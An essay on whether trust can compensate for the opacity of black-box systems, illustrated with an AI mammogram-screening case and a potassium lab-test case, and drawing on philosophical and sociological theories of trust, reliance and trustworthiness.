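# Can trust make up for opacity? Black boxes, complex systems and machine learning in medicine

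## What a black box is, and what it means to trust one

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe, but not the steps between them. Few patients know how a laboratory gets a cholesterol reading from a tube of blood, and few passengers know how an autopilot holds an aircraft on course, yet they rely on both. Philosophers of science took up the subject in the 2000s because of computer simulations, which run through more steps than anyone can check. Machine learning then widened the subject. Its programs work by fitting a mathematical model to examples rather than by following rules a programmer wrote, so even their makers may be unable to explain a particular result. Much of the debate concerns medicine, where doctors already use such programs to read scans and predict risk, and where a wrong result can be fatal. People commonly rely on trust when they use systems they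 cannot inspect, but how far trust can make up for the missing knowledge is disputed.

### One mammogram

Suppose a woman attends routine breast screening. A program analyses her mammogram, the X-ray image of the breast, and gives it a score of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a stronger suspicion of a tumour. It also marks a small area of the image. The radiologist, the doctor who reads the image, looks there and sees ordinary tissue. She cannot say why the score is so high, and neither can the patient or the developer. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) points out that even the designers of deep neural networks, the kind of model at issue here, cannot examine the reasoning behind each output.

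The woman is invented, but the set-up is realistic. In the experiment behind *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists saw a score for the whole examination and marks showing the location and score of each finding. These marks show where to look but don't explain why. The score can also affect how a case is handled. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, any case with a risk score of 10 went to a consensus meeting of radiologists, whatever the two human readers had concluded.

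Developers produce a model of this kind by training it on examples, without writing down what a tumour looks like. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations on the brightness values of the image. The calculations contain adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, often millions of them. The developers feed in a mammogram whose outcome they know and compare the network's score with that outcome, and a learning procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the error slightly. They repeat this over a very large collection. For Insight MMG, a program from the company Lunit, the collection held 170,230 mammograms, from 36,468 women with breast cancer and 133,762 healthy women, according to *Effect of Benign Biopsy Findings on an Artificial Intelligence–Based Cancer Detector*.

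The developers can state how well the result performs, mostly using two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, a program working alone had a sensitivity of 67.1% and a specificity of 93.0%, while the radiologists had 69.9% and 77.6%. Only the difference in specificity was statistically significant.

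Even with good figures of this sort, a high score can be hard to interpret, because few of the women in a screening programme have cancer. In that comparison the program flagged about 71 of every 1,000 examinations, and roughly one of the 71 was a cancer. The radiologists recalled about 225 to find the same one. The results also depend on the cutoff above which a score counts as a flag. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* looked back at women whom radiologists had already recalled for further tests. With the cutoff at 1 on a scale from 0 to 95, the program would have prevented 30.1% of the false-positive recalls, but sensitivity would have fallen from 96.7% to 91.1%. So the radiologist who sees the 0.94 may know a good deal about the program's record over thousands of women without knowing why it flagged this one.

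### What nobody can follow

Philosophers call her predicament epistemic opacity. On the standard definition, from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009), a process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that matter for justifying its result. It is *essentially* opaque to her if, given her nature, she could never know them all.

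The weak point of the definition is the word "relevant". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that it creates a dilemma for simulations, and the same dilemma arises for the mammogram. If we divide the process into large pieces (image in, score out), the radiologist knows them all, so the process is not opaque. If we divide it into single multiplications, she could never know them all, but it is hard to maintain that each one is relevant. Durán and Formanek had tried to repair the definition by calling a process opaque when people cannot check its correctness by hand. Beisbart finds this too narrow and instead calls a method opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. His version suits the mammogram better, because an engineer with a second computer could confirm that every multiplication behind the 0.94 was correct, and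 the radiologist would still not know why this patch of tissue scored high and the patch beside it did not.

Writers also differ over what "opacity" describes. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that it sometimes refers to a property of the system and sometimes to the situation of the people who deal with it. The difference matters in practice because changing the people or the rules of access would remove only some kinds of opacity. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, summarise Jenna Burrell's standard 2016 list of sources: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity.

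All of them can be present at once in the mammogram case. The company may keep the weights and training images secret, which disclosure would fix. The radiologist may be unable to read the code even if she has it, and training or a colleague who programs would help. But even with every file and a doctorate in computer science, she would face millions of weights acting together, more than anyone can hold in mind. Secrecy and complexity can also occur separately. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is a black box because it is proprietary; Doboszewski and Elder note that nothing in its documentation suggests it is too complex to understand.

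Only the opacity of scale and complexity could be "essential" in Humphreys's sense. Even then, the claim that no human could remove it applies to a particular process, not to the task the process performs. Humphreys allows that the opacity between model and application would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now require simulation. But this would be because scientists had stopped using the opaque method, not because they had come to understand it. Similarly, a hospital could in principle replace the network with an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow directly, though it might not read mammograms as well.

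Burrell's list concerns where opacity comes from. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill and identifies three levels at which even expert builders and users may lack knowledge of a system: the algorithm, or high-level rule that turns inputs into outputs; the code that carries out the rule; and the particular run, on a given machine with given data.

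At the level of the algorithm, the mammogram engineers know the learning procedure perfectly well, but they do not know the rule it produced. Given the weights and the image, they could trace the response of every unit through to the final score, at least in a smaller network. They still could not say how much each unit contributed or why the network scored the image as suspicious.

Code can contain undetected errors even when the science behind it is well understood. Cosmologists had relied on two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and discovered errors in their numerical integration only by running the same model through both. An error in the code that prepares a mammogram for the network could go unnoticed in the same way.

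Creel's example for runs is a balloon-borne telescope, where cosmic rays flip bits in the hardware and corrupt the data. Nobody could find that fault by reading the program. Hospitals face more ordinary versions of this problem. Lunit's training images came from X-ray machines by GE Healthcare, Hologic and Siemens, so an image from another make is unlike anything in the training set, and a software update may change the model from one month to the next. Creel stresses that knowledge at one level does not bring knowledge at another. A hospital could log every run in full detail and still learn nothing about the rule behind the scores.

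Anders Søgaard divides the opacity of the algorithm further, into inference opacity and training opacity, and Hatherley and colleagues apply his distinction to medicine. Inference opacity means that experts who inspect a model cannot say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output. It results from the model's size, and it troubles the radiologist who wants to know why this image scored 0.94. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data produced the weights. Even the order of the examples affects the result. If Lunit's engineers had shuffled the same 170,230 mammograms differently, they would probably have ended up with different weights, and perhaps with a different score for this woman. A doctor can defend a diagnosis by pointing to a feature of the image or to earlier patients who looked the same and had cancer. Inference opacity prevents the program from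 providing the first kind of explanation, and training opacity prevents it from providing the second.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

The radiologist can still act on the score. Doing so means relying on the program, or acting on the expectation that it will perform as needed, much as a commuter relies on a punctual bus. In this field, "trust" often means reliance with little or no checking, and many philosophers add an expectation of goodwill or commitment. A radiologist who re-examines every marked area relies on the program while monitoring it, whereas one who orders a biopsy because the score is above 0.9 trusts it, at least in the first sense.

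Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, insist on distinguishing trust from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness consists of the properties of a person or thing that give others good reason to trust it. Either can therefore exist without the other.

Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for more than twenty years without any medical qualification, until a court found her guilty of fraud. Her patients very probably trusted her, and their trust was misplaced. They could not see how she reasoned, but neither can the patients of honest psychiatrists. Learning that she had no medical qualification would have changed their minds, and anyone could have understood that fact without knowing how she reached a diagnosis. Knowing how someone reasons is therefore different from knowing whether they are trustworthy, and a person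 may learn one without learning the other.

Durán and Pozzi draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice, which describes the opposite failure. A listener with a prejudice about a speaker's gender or race fails to recognise that she is trustworthy and gives her word less credit than it deserves. Radiologists can make either mistake with a program, by following one that fails on their hospital's images or ignoring one that does well on them.

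A hospital should therefore want calibrated reliance, not simply more trust. Calibrated reliance means that doctors follow the program when it is right and override it when it is wrong. A case from *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* shows how much this can matter. A prototype program flagged a small cancer in a 63-year-old woman's mammogram, taken more than three years before her diagnosis. Only one of seven radiologists recalled her after reading the image unaided, but four more did after seeing the flag. Those four were right to change their minds, but because the woman had cancer, the case shows only how they responded to a correct flag. It doesn't show what they would have done with a false alarm, even though most alarms in screening are false.

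### Three readings of the question

The claim that trust makes up for opacity can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it do not always mean the same one.

To say that trust makes up for opacity may mean that trust removes the radiologist's ignorance. This looks unpromising as a claim about the program's inner steps, since coming to trust the program teaches her nothing about its weights. But she also didn't know whether the woman has a tumour. People learn most of what they know from sources whose workings they never examine, and she might conceivably learn this from a trusted program without knowing why it gave its answer.

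Or the claim may mean that trust lets people act even though they remain ignorant. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, describes opacity as a practical condition in which whoever has to decide cannot survey the steps in time, and can weigh the benefit of the output against the effort of surveying them. He finds the same condition in other people's minds and in governments that must work through officials. On this reading, the claim is about behaviour, so it can be true even where trust is a mistake, as when Alemi's patients acted on her advice for two decades.

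Disagreement is sharpest over the most demanding version, which holds that trust can justify acting in ignorance. Hatherley and colleagues describe a "justification problem", taken from Maya Krishnan, according to which clinicians who cannot understand the reasoning behind a recommendation are not justified in accepting it. But Doboszewski and Elder maintain that people can establish trust in a method without understanding how it works, as they have long done with scientific instruments. For machine learning in their own field of astronomy, though, they require independent checks by other methods. The central question is whether good evidence that a program is reliable can substitute for understanding how it reaches its results.

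Trust could make up for opacity on one of these readings and not on another, so the evidence has to be judged against each. Interviews in which doctors say why they follow a program are evidence about whether trust lets people act, but they cannot settle whether people should. A trial in which radiologists find more cancers with the program's help is evidence about whether following it is justified, but it does not reveal the steps behind the 0.94. An experiment in which an explanation enables doctors to predict the program's next score would be evidence about whether the ignorance itself can be reduced.

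## Theories of trust as a way of acting without full knowledge

Sociologists have mostly asked how trust lets people act despite what they don't know. They developed their answers using the examples of merchants, doctors and politicians, and an ordinary medical case is enough to test those answers.

In an invented but ordinary case, a man of sixty takes a tablet for high blood pressure. His doctor sends a blood sample to the hospital laboratory, which reports a potassium level of 6.1 millimoles per litre, well above the normal range. Too much potassium can disturb the rhythm of the heart, and his type of tablet can raise it. The doctor phones to tell him to stop the tablet and to ask him to come in the next morning for a second test, and he stops taking it. If the result is right, he may have avoided a dangerous heart problem. If it is wrong, perhaps because red blood cells burst in the tube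 and leaked their potassium, he has gone without his medicine unnecessarily.

### Between knowledge and ignorance

Later theorists keep returning to a few lines by the German sociologist Georg Simmel. His *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies* (1906) describes confidence in someone as a hypothesis about that person's future conduct that is certain enough to act on. Confidence lies between knowing the person and not knowing him, because complete knowledge would make trust unnecessary and complete ignorance would leave no basis for it.

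The patient is in this position because he has a little knowledge. His doctor has treated him for years, and the number came from the hospital. If he had run the analysis himself and understood it, he would know his potassium level without having to trust anyone. He would have thrown away a slip of paper with "6.1" on it if a stranger in the street had handed it to him.

How much a person needs to know about another depends on their relationship. Simmel observes that a merchant selling grain needs to know only whether the buyer can pay, but must learn about a partner's morals and temperament before taking him on. Where traditions and institutions are reliable, people can deal with each other knowing only a few outward facts. The patient doesn't know who tested his sample and has no reason to ask. If there were no laboratory, only a self-taught chemist in the next village, he would want to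 know a good deal about the chemist.

### How trust narrows a decision

Niklas Luhmann built the most influential sociological theory of trust on this idea. He wanted to know what trust does for the person who gives it. In *Trust and Power*, he begins by observing that someone who trusted nothing could not even get up in the morning, because anything might happen and they could not prepare for all of it. Luhmann calls this excess of possibilities complexity, and he regards trust as one way of reducing it.

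The patient faces a small version of the problem. A nurse may have put his name on another man's tube, the analyser may be reading high, or the doctor may have looked at last year's result. Each possibility calls for a different response, and he cannot investigate any of them before the morning. So he acts as if someone had ruled most of them out, which frees him to think about what he can influence, such as whether to ask for a different tablet.

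Esposito (2024), in *The Dilemma of Trust in the Risk Society*, uses Luhmann's phrase "controlled indifference" for this attitude. People who trust monitor their own trust instead of checking the individual facts, so they deal with the facts only indirectly. The patient will not inspect the analyser, but he will notice if the doctor sounds unsure or if a newspaper reports that the laboratory has mixed up samples. He also knows that if the laboratory lets him down, he can withdraw his trust by asking for a test elsewhere or ignoring the next result.

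People can withdraw trust suddenly. Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, gives the example of people who learn that a scientist has falsified data to publish something spectacular. One such event can destroy trust built over years of good conduct, because it leads people to reinterpret all the earlier conduct.

This kind of control takes much less effort than checking the facts, but it also detects fewer errors. If burst cells spoiled the first blood sample, a second test will probably show a normal level and the doctor will put the man back on his tablet. But if the laboratory's analyser reads high all week, a second test there will also come back high, and the doctor and the man will both take the agreement as confirmation.

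### What distrust costs, and what trust is not

Distrust also reduces complexity, as Esposito explains, and it can even be a relief, because the distrustful person accepts very little as a basis for decisions and need not weigh the rest. A patient who distrusts the laboratory simply ignores the potassium result and keeps taking his tablet. But he then depends more heavily on the little that he does accept. If he goes only by how he feels, he may miss the danger, since high potassium often causes no symptoms until it is dangerous.

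Distrust also reduces a person's options. Someone who distrusts laboratories must rely on what he can observe of his own body, without the hundred measurements that a more trusting person could act on. Luhmann sees the same loss across whole societies. Lack of trust prevents people from taking medicine early, and it leads wealthy Brazilians to invest in superfluous apartment buildings rather than in industry. With less activity, the system works less well, which gives people more reason to hold back.

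Luhmann distinguishes trust from familiarity and confidence. Familiarity is the unquestioned background of daily life, such as the look of the surgery and the doctor's voice on the telephone. Confidence, as he uses the word, is an expectation that people hold without considering any alternative, as when they leave the house in the morning without a weapon. Trust involves a choice, because the patient could have refused to stop the tablet, and if stopping turns out badly he will regret his own decision as well as blame the laboratory. Luhmann adds that the possible damage must be greater than the advantage sought. Otherwise the patient could calculate that the risk was worth taking and would not need trust.

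Hope also differs from trust. A patient who hopes that his heart is sound, whatever anyone does, has nobody from whom he could withdraw that hope. Esposito points out that hoping requires no decision and disregards the ways things might go wrong, whereas a person who trusts has considered, at least implicitly, that he might be disappointed and has gone ahead.

### The doctor at the front of the system

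If someone asked the patient what he trusts, he would probably name his doctor. He has never thought about the laboratory's accreditation. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens included this trust in individuals in his account of modern institutions, which deals with abstract or expert systems such as medicine and aviation. These are bodies of technical knowledge and organisation that people depend on without understanding them. *Trust is a Verb!* (Eyal, Au and Capotescu, 2024) summarises his view: people trust such a system through the individuals they meet at its "access points", but they trust those individuals partly because they believe the technical knowledge behind them is correct. The doctor's manner therefore helps reassure the patient about medicine as a whole.

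The arrangement is useful, but it can put trust in the wrong place. A doctor's warmth and attention are no evidence that an analyser two miles away is properly calibrated. Eyal and colleagues found signs that people judge their own doctor and the medical system differently. They surveyed 382 Americans who had had COVID-19, 334 of whom had Long COVID, the illness that persists after the infection. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated their trust in "my doctor" at 3.88 on average, higher than for any other source except their own research. Yet 79% described bad encounters with doctors, and many complained that doctors had "gaslit" them. The researchers recruited through online patient groups, so the figures do not describe patients in general, but they suggest that "my doctor" brought to mind a familiar, kindly figure who stood in for a medical system that had often disappointed them.

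Adding another guarantor does not always increase trust. Eyal and colleagues describe a 1998 survey for the biotechnology company Monsanto in which British respondents expressed high trust in genetically modified food. When a later round mentioned that the British government was satisfied the product was safe, trust fell sharply. Memories of the government's handling of "mad cow" disease were still fresh. Accrediting a laboratory will therefore reassure only people who trust the accrediting body.

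### Experts who cannot check

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in the 1980s that even experts usually have to trust other experts. A layperson can have good reason to believe something because she has good reason to think that an expert has the evidence, and experts rely on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for the whole experiment alone. He concluded that either a person can know something for which other people hold the evidence, or only the group knows it and no member does. Simmel had already remarked that most scientists must use countless results they cannot verify directly, so their work depends on faith in the honour of others.

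The same is true of the people behind the potassium result.

| | Knows | Takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | His doctor's past conduct; how he feels | That the result is right and that stopping the tablet is wise |
| Doctor | Which levels are dangerous; that the tablet can raise potassium; that burst cells can mimic the effect | That the laboratory ran its checks that day |
| Laboratory scientist | How the analyser works; its readings on control samples that morning | That the name on the tube is the right one; that the manufacturer's reference solutions are accurate |
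| Accreditation assessor | The laboratory's written procedures; its past results on comparison samples | That the records are honest and that staff work the same way when nobody is visiting |

Nobody in the table has the full justification for "this man's potassium is 6.1". The assessor may never learn that the patient exists. If the patient retrained as a biochemist, he would have more of the justification but would still have to trust the manufacturer. Although nobody can check everything, the arrangement places somebody close enough to catch many of the likelier errors. The scientist can spot an analyser that has drifted, and the doctor can notice that the number does not fit the patient in front of her, though neither could do the other's check.

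### The gap that reasons leave

If the patient knew all of this, he would have good reasons to stop the tablet, but they would not make him certain. Simmel suspected that trust involves something besides knowledge. In a footnote, he describes a faith in other people that resembles religious faith and needs no proof of their worthiness, and he suggests that even the most businesslike forms of confidence contain some of it.

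In *The Leap of Faith* (2006), the German sociologist Guido Möllering takes up this suggestion and sorts the usual explanations of trust into three. People trust because they have reasons, because they follow routines and expect others to keep to their roles, or because trust has grown through repeated dealings. All three apply to the patient. The doctor would gain nothing by misleading him, patients ordinarily do what doctors advise about test results, and her earlier advice has turned out well. Yet each leaves some uncertainty, because the doctor might still be wrong today. Möllering argues that if any of them removed the uncertainty altogether, it would also remove the need for trust.

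He argues that people bridge the gap through what he calls suspension. They go on as if the remaining uncertainty had been resolved in their favour, though they know it has not been. Möllering (2006) adds in *Why do we trust?*, a shorter statement of the view, that people who set uncertainty aside know they may have to bring it back if the facts go against them, which distinguishes suspension from blind faith. The patient who stops taking his tablet and turns up for the second test has suspended his doubts for a night.

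Eyal and colleagues object that a "leap of faith" is a theorist's picture of what people do. A scholar can answer every reason for trusting with another doubt, indefinitely, and conclude that anyone who acts must have leapt. The Long COVID patients they interviewed described something more like searching for a handhold. One woman had read that a dormant virus might cause her illness and had got lost in contradictory studies. She then met several women in an online group who, like her, had had glandular fever when young, and this gave her "something I could have hung on to". She asked her doctor for a test only after that. The objection applies more to the image of a leap than to the idea behind it, since she had found a coincidence, not proof, and still had to set the remaining doubt aside. But it does show that people care where they stop asking, and want to be able to tell themselves and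 others that they stopped at a sensible place.

### Whether trusting people are right to trust

Luhmann's mechanism does not require the laboratory to be reliable. A patient can treat possibilities as settled, watch for warning signs and stand ready to withdraw even if the analyser is wrong every day. The patients of Zholia Alemi, the unqualified psychiatrist, may well have done all of that. The theory fits their behaviour as well as it fits that of people with honest psychiatrists, so we cannot use it to determine which of them were right to trust.

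According to Eyal and colleagues, Luhmann held that people always have reasons for trusting, but use them mainly to preserve their self-respect and justify themselves to others. He was explaining how social life is possible, and it is possible even when a fair amount of trust is misplaced.

His account of control does, however, show what a justification would require. A patient who watches his trust and not the facts needs signs that would change when the facts did. The doctor's calm voice would sound the same if the analyser were faulty, so it is poor evidence that the analyser works. Comparison samples are much better evidence, because a laboratory whose analyser reads high will get them wrong. The patient never sees those results. His trust still has a basis, even though he could not say what it is, if somebody competent sees them and would act on a bad one.

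The theory also has trouble explaining why people trust. In *The Indeterminacy of Trust*, their reply to Esposito and Möllering, Eyal, Au and Capotescu (2024) point out that by Luhmann's own account familiarity, confidence, distrust, hope and rational prediction also reduce complexity. The need to reduce complexity therefore cannot explain why a patient trusted when he might have distrusted or calculated. They also cite Luhmann's admission that one can regard a visit to the doctor either as a risky choice or as unavoidable confidence in medicine. They argue that the answer depends on how the patient sees and presents the visit, and that a sociologist cannot settle it by definition. This seems right about individual cases, but it does not refute the more general claim that people who had to check everything could not act at all.

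### When more information makes trust harder

Esposito gives a reason to doubt that a hospital could win patients' trust in its laboratory by publishing everything about it, including error rates, spoiled samples and the assessor's reports. She uses Luhmann's distinction between danger and risk. A danger is harm that may simply befall people. It becomes a risk once they could have decided otherwise, because they may then regret their decision. More knowledge turns dangers into risks because it shows people what could go wrong and what they could do about it. If a patient learns from the hospital's report that samples sometimes spoil in transit and that another laboratory across town has a lower error rate, using his usual laboratory becomes a choice for which he might blame himself.

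People also tolerate less harm from other people's decisions than from their own. Esposito's example is reckless driving, which people accept less readily as passengers than as drivers. Since trusting means leaving a decision to somebody else, people trust less as they become more aware of risk, and she thinks this happens no matter how competent the decision-makers are or how openly they decide. Yet people cannot do without experts, so they depend on them without quite trusting them. Eyal and colleagues quote one such person, a father in an earlier study of the MMR vaccine, who accepted that the risk to his child might be very small but still asked whether he could ever forgive himself.

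Esposito offers an argument and a few illustrations but no measurements, and the essay she was replying to contains evidence that points both ways. Eyal and colleagues interviewed 91 people with Long COVID. Many used information to build trust, by tracing claims from a Facebook page to a medical journal or by cross-checking several unrelated sources. Others found that good sources contradicted each other, and each new article gave them more to doubt. The woman who had worried about the dormant virus came to trust a doctor who listened to her for fifteen minutes and then told her to put her notebook down, stop reading research and let the doctor handle it. The same words might have offended her at the start of the appointment. These are recollections from mostly well-educated volunteers, and people tend to make their past decisions sound reasonable. Still, the interviews make it doubtful that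 information generally lowers trust.

The kind of information probably matters more than the amount. A patient who reads a list of everything that can go wrong in a laboratory gains new doubts and no way to settle them. If he reads that the laboratory correctly measured samples sent by an outside body last month, that addresses a doubt he might actually have. Neither piece of information explains how the analyser works. Where a report lowers his trust, that may be the correct result, for example if the laboratory spoils one sample in five.

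### Ignorance that serves someone

Other people can create and maintain a patient's ignorance, so complexity is not always the only cause, and someone may be to blame. Suppose the laboratory's owner knows that the analyser often reads high but says nothing, because a replacement is expensive and repeat tests bring in fees. The owner then profits from the patient's controlled indifference. A theory in which trust is valuable because it makes ignorance bearable may help the owner, since patients who are content not to know will not demand to be told.

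Simmel observes that a person, unlike a potassium level or any other object of knowledge, can choose to reveal or hide herself, and so can mislead others. A successful lie lets clever people direct the less crafty. Because lying usually benefits a few and harms many, he calls the effort to remove deception from social life democratic. In *Inviting or Avoiding Deception through Trust?*, Möllering (2008) argues that relations of trust both enable and prevent deception, and even both require and forbid it.

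Something may be a black box to one person and not to another because somebody arranged it that way. Esposito, in *Opacity and Complexity of Learning Black Boxes*, recommends asking to whom a system is obscure and why. The reasons may include a company's wish for confidentiality.

A defender of trust can accept all this and reply that the owner has exploited trust by disabling the control it depends on. Luhmann's patient stays indifferent only as long as he could learn of a failure and withdraw. By hiding the faulty readings, the owner keeps the patient indifferent while removing that control. The remedy is disclosure, though not necessarily to the patient, who could do little with calibration records. An assessor could have the right to see them instead, provided the assessor can read them and is not paid by the owner to overlook faults. The defender can add that some ignorance would survive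 complete honesty, since the patient would still have to act by the morning even if the laboratory published every file.

Simmel thought that human relations need some reserve and that complete mutual transparency would change them beyond recognition. He would therefore not have treated all concealment as abuse. A laboratory, for example, rightly keeps one patient's results from another, who loses nothing by it.

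The reply is weaker where people have no alternative, because withdrawal puts pressure on a laboratory only if patients can find out about its failures and use another one. In a town with a single hospital, the man with the high potassium result may come to distrust the laboratory entirely and still have his blood tested there. Giddens described such cases as "tacit acceptance of circumstances in which other alternatives are largely foreclosed". A hospital that counts only how many patients come back for tests cannot distinguish this acceptance from trust.

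## Arguments over whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

The man with the high potassium result depended on an analyser, but if carelessness had spoiled his sample, he could have blamed the people who handled it. It is less clear who would be to blame when a mammogram program is involved. Suppose the program gives a woman's image a score of 0.03. Her radiologist, who has a hundred more images to read, glances at it and clears it. A year later, a surgeon removes a large tumour. The woman may feel that the radiologist betrayed her trust, and the radiologist may feel the same about the company. Philosophers disagree about whether the radiologist could also have trusted the program, or only relied on it.

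### What trust adds to reliance

Durán and Pozzi describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", a phrase they take from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. The extra factor is needed because people can rely on someone without trusting them. Annette Baier's example, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used them as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed his neighbours without betraying them.

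Baier argues that trust differs from mere reliance because someone who trusts depends on another person's goodwill, and is therefore exposed to harm if it is missing. Karen Jones argued in 1996 that the difference is an expectation that the other person will be moved, directly and favourably, by the thought that someone is counting on her. For Hawley, to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet it. A surgeon who dislikes her patient but takes her duties seriously is trustworthy on Hawley's account, though perhaps not on the other two. Hawley's account also explains why it makes no sense to distrust a doctor for being unable to repair cars, since she never committed to repairing them.

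Betrayal is the usual test for the extra factor that separates trust from reliance. Someone whose friend gives away their secret can reasonably feel betrayed and ask for an apology. The owner of a lamp that fails can be annoyed, but it would be absurd to want an apology from the lamp. People do swear at cars that won't start, but the test concerns which reactions are appropriate, and most drivers would later admit that the car had not wronged them.

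### The case against trusting AI

Two papers from 2020 apply this analysis to AI. Mark Ryan's covers AI in general, and Hatherley's, which he wrote alone, concerns the limits of trust in medical AI. Their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To trust someone is to rely on them and also to expect goodwill from them or hold them to a commitment.
2. Only something that has motives, or can bear responsibility for what it does, can live up to such an expectation or betray it.
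3. AI systems have no motives and cannot bear responsibility.
4. Therefore people can rely on AI systems but cannot properly trust them.

Hatherley argues that we rely on people when we predict that they will behave in a certain way, and trust them when we judge that they ought to. The radiologist can predict that a score of 0.03 will usually be right, but the program has no obligation to her. Hatherley concludes that the pursuit of trustworthy AI rests on a "conceptual misunderstanding".

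Ryan considers what he calls the rational account, on which trusting someone just means predicting, from how often they have done as expected, that they will do so again. Motives don't matter on this account, so a program could be trusted. Ryan objects that the account describes only reliance, since it cannot explain why some failures deserve blame and others only disappointment. His objection assumes that all trust can be betrayed, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks this is true of only one kind of trust.

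Durán and Pozzi separate this conceptual argument from an ethical one that often accompanies it. If hospitals speak of trusting a program, its makers may find it easier to shift responsibility onto the program. Everyone involved in the missed tumour could blame the program. This prediction about how people behave could be true even if the conceptual argument failed.

Even if the conceptual argument succeeds, it doesn't imply that the radiologist was wrong to act on the score, because she might have had excellent grounds for relying on it.

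### Replies that look for someone to answer

Georg Starke and colleagues (2022) hold that AI systems have some of what trust requires. Durán and Pozzi group them with writers who credit such systems with minimal agency, which includes intentions in a thin sense and is supposed to be enough for the systems to bear commitments. This is hard to accept for a program that turns an image into a number. Perhaps it "aims" to find tumours, but it could not understand the woman's complaint or make amends.

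A less ambitious reply assigns the commitments to people and does not attribute a mind to the program. Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, describes trust as a relationship between clinicians, an application and the practitioners who develop it. Clinicians give the application discretionary authority over a medical question, meaning they let it settle the question for them. The practitioners took on commitments by inviting clinicians to do this. The radiologist can therefore hold that the program *ought* to have flagged the tumour, much as the buyer of a car under warranty holds that it ought to start, though the maker must answer if it doesn't. Nickel avoids claiming that anyone trusts the application itself. He rejects the assumption that the thing expected to perform must also be the party answerable for its performance.

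Margit Sutrop (2019) accepts the whole argument against trusting machines and concludes that "trust in AI" must be trust in designers and developers. In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (2021), von Eschenbach extends this trust to the wider socio-technical system, which includes the people and organisations among whom the software operates. He holds that trust requires transparency, because in moral matters how and why something is done counts as well as whether it succeeds. Since the methods for explaining black boxes still leave most observers unable to understand them, he thinks it more fruitful to make the wider system trustworthy.

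Trusting the people behind a machine, rather than the machine itself, raises a difficulty. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that scientists manage their dependence on each other through trust between agents who can take responsibility, and that this breaks down when nobody understands the tool, so that they rely on it blindly. In the potassium case, somebody was in a position to know or check whatever another person took on trust about the test. But nobody knows the rule that produced 0.03, so the radiologist cannot trust anyone to have checked it.

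The developers can still answer for which images they used, how they tested the program and whether they reported the failures. If the company had kept quiet after finding that the program missed tumours of this kind, the woman would have a complaint against people, and the betrayal test would clearly apply. Trusting the developers therefore means trusting their honesty and care, but the program's rule still has to be judged by its results.

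### Trusting a rope

C. Thi Nguyen rejects the premise that trust always involves goodwill or commitment. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), he describes a form of trust in which we rely on something and put aside questions about its reliability. A climber who trusts her rope in this way has stopped wondering whether it will hold, so she can think about the rock. She doesn't have to attribute motives to the rope to trust it.

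Nguyen also has an answer to the betrayal test. He says that people who trust an object in this way treat it as part of themselves, and can feel betrayed by a phone much as they feel betrayed by their own memory. The comparison is apt, since nobody expects an apology from a phone or a memory. But this seems to be a different feeling from that of the woman, who thinks someone *wronged* her. A defender of the older analysis could accept Nguyen's kind of trust and still reserve the word "betrayal" for what the woman feels.

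Ordinary usage gives some support to both sides. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) draws on work by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that the words people connect with trust fall into two broad families, performance trust (being reliable and capable) and moral trust (being sincere and ethical). People tend to judge machines on performance, but they usually judge other people on both. If that is right, Ryan's opening premise describes part of what people mean by trust but leaves out the part they most often apply to machines.

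Wood proposes that we begin by treating opaque AI somewhat as handlers treat working dogs. He develops the idea mainly for military systems but extends it to medicine. A handler can know a dog's habits and limits without following its thoughts, and remains responsible for what the dog does. Wood admits the analogy is imperfect. One difference that matters in a hospital is that a handler works with the same dog for years, whereas a software update can change a program overnight.

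### Trust as reliance without monitoring

If trust means no longer questioning, people who trust a system should check it less. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, build on this idea by defining trust as reliance with little or no monitoring, and they don't require goodwill. In simple trust, a person stops monitoring without any belief about whether the system is trustworthy. In reflective trust, a person believes the system is trustworthy but keeps checking it. In full or "paradigmatic" trust, a person checks little *because* they believe the system is trustworthy.

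They illustrate this with four doctors who use the same program.

| | Checks little | Checks a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Has a well-founded belief that the program is trustworthy | Has used it many times, learned its typical errors and discussed its workings with the engineers | Thinks it useful, but only if a skilled doctor watches for obvious errors |
| Has no well-founded belief | Likes the interface, or has heard colleagues praise it | Started the job a few days ago and has never used it |

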